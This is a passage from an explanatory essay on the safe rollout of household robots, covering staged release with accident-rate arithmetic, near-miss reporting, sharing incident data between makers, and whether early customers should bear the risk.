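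Answering robots' calls for help is also expensive. If 100,000 robots each ask for five minutes of help a day, the company needs more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Engineers can use the calls to learn which scenes the robots find difficult, but a robot doesn't call when it confidently misjudges a scene. If it never notices the cord, it won't call anyone before it pulls the pitcher off the table. Engineers could look for such cases by reviewing a random sample of ordinary recordings, but this would reduce households' privacy.

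Staged release limits how many homes an unknown flaw can affect. The table compares two invented accidents in fleets of different sizes, assuming each robot places 20 objects a day.

| Robots in homes | Accident in 1 of 100,000 placements | Accident in 1 of 10 million placements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every 50 days | Every 14 years |
| 10,000 | Twice a day | Every 50 days |
| 100,000 | 20 times a day | Every 5 days |

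Suppose the company needs ten days to repair the more common fault after the first accident. A fleet of 100,000 would have about 200 more accidents in that time, while a fleet of 100 would have about an 18% chance of one more. Starting with a small fleet therefore prevents nearly all the harm from this fault. The rarer fault will almost certainly not appear in the first stage, so the company will discover it only after thousands of homes have a robot.

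Recording near misses can reveal a hazard sooner than recording only accidents. If one in 100 cups left sticking out over the edge of a table eventually falls, a company that records every badly placed cup will see the problem about 100 times as often as one that records only the falls. Each report should include the version of the robot's control policy, what the robot was carrying and who was nearby.

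Sharing these reports between companies would also help. Suppose ten makers each have 10,000 robots with the same rare fault. If they keep their records private, each maker learns of the fault only from its own accident, so ten families are harmed before all the makers know. If the first maker publishes what happened, the other nine have a chance to fix the fault before their own robots cause an accident.

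### Who takes the risk?

The obvious objection is that customers then do the testing, and some get hurt. A buyer may accept that risk, but the buyer's toddler, guests and cleaner haven't agreed to it. The company collects both the payment and the data.

Supporters of staged release can reply that some households have to go first, because laboratory tests can't reveal a factor that nobody listed and no realistic trial is long enough to rule out rare injuries. Waiting for complete evidence would therefore mean never using home robots, even to help people who can't manage chores themselves. A company can also tell the first households what is unknown, pay for any harm and withdraw the robot quickly if something goes wrong.

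That reply is convincing if the surprises are mostly broken cups, but much weaker if they include burned children, because compensation cannot undo a burn. How acceptable it is to learn from customers therefore depends on whether the physical limits and the restricted domain keep the first accidents minor.

But those restrictions also limit what the company can learn. A fleet that carries only cold drinks could complete 30,000 robot-years without an injury and provide almost no direct evidence about whether the robots can carry hot tea safely. If the company then lifts the ban on hot drinks, the families in the next stage face a danger that no earlier family has faced.

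Harmless substitutes can narrow this gap. Tsai and colleagues suggest using water and a padded moving obstacle in laboratory spill tests. A company could do something similar in homes by having the robot serve lukewarm drinks for a year and recording every spill near a person. Whenever a drink landed on someone, the company would learn of a situation in which hot tea would have caused a burn. The method works less well for the stove, because cold oil doesn't smoke and so can't be used to test whether the robot would notice smoke.
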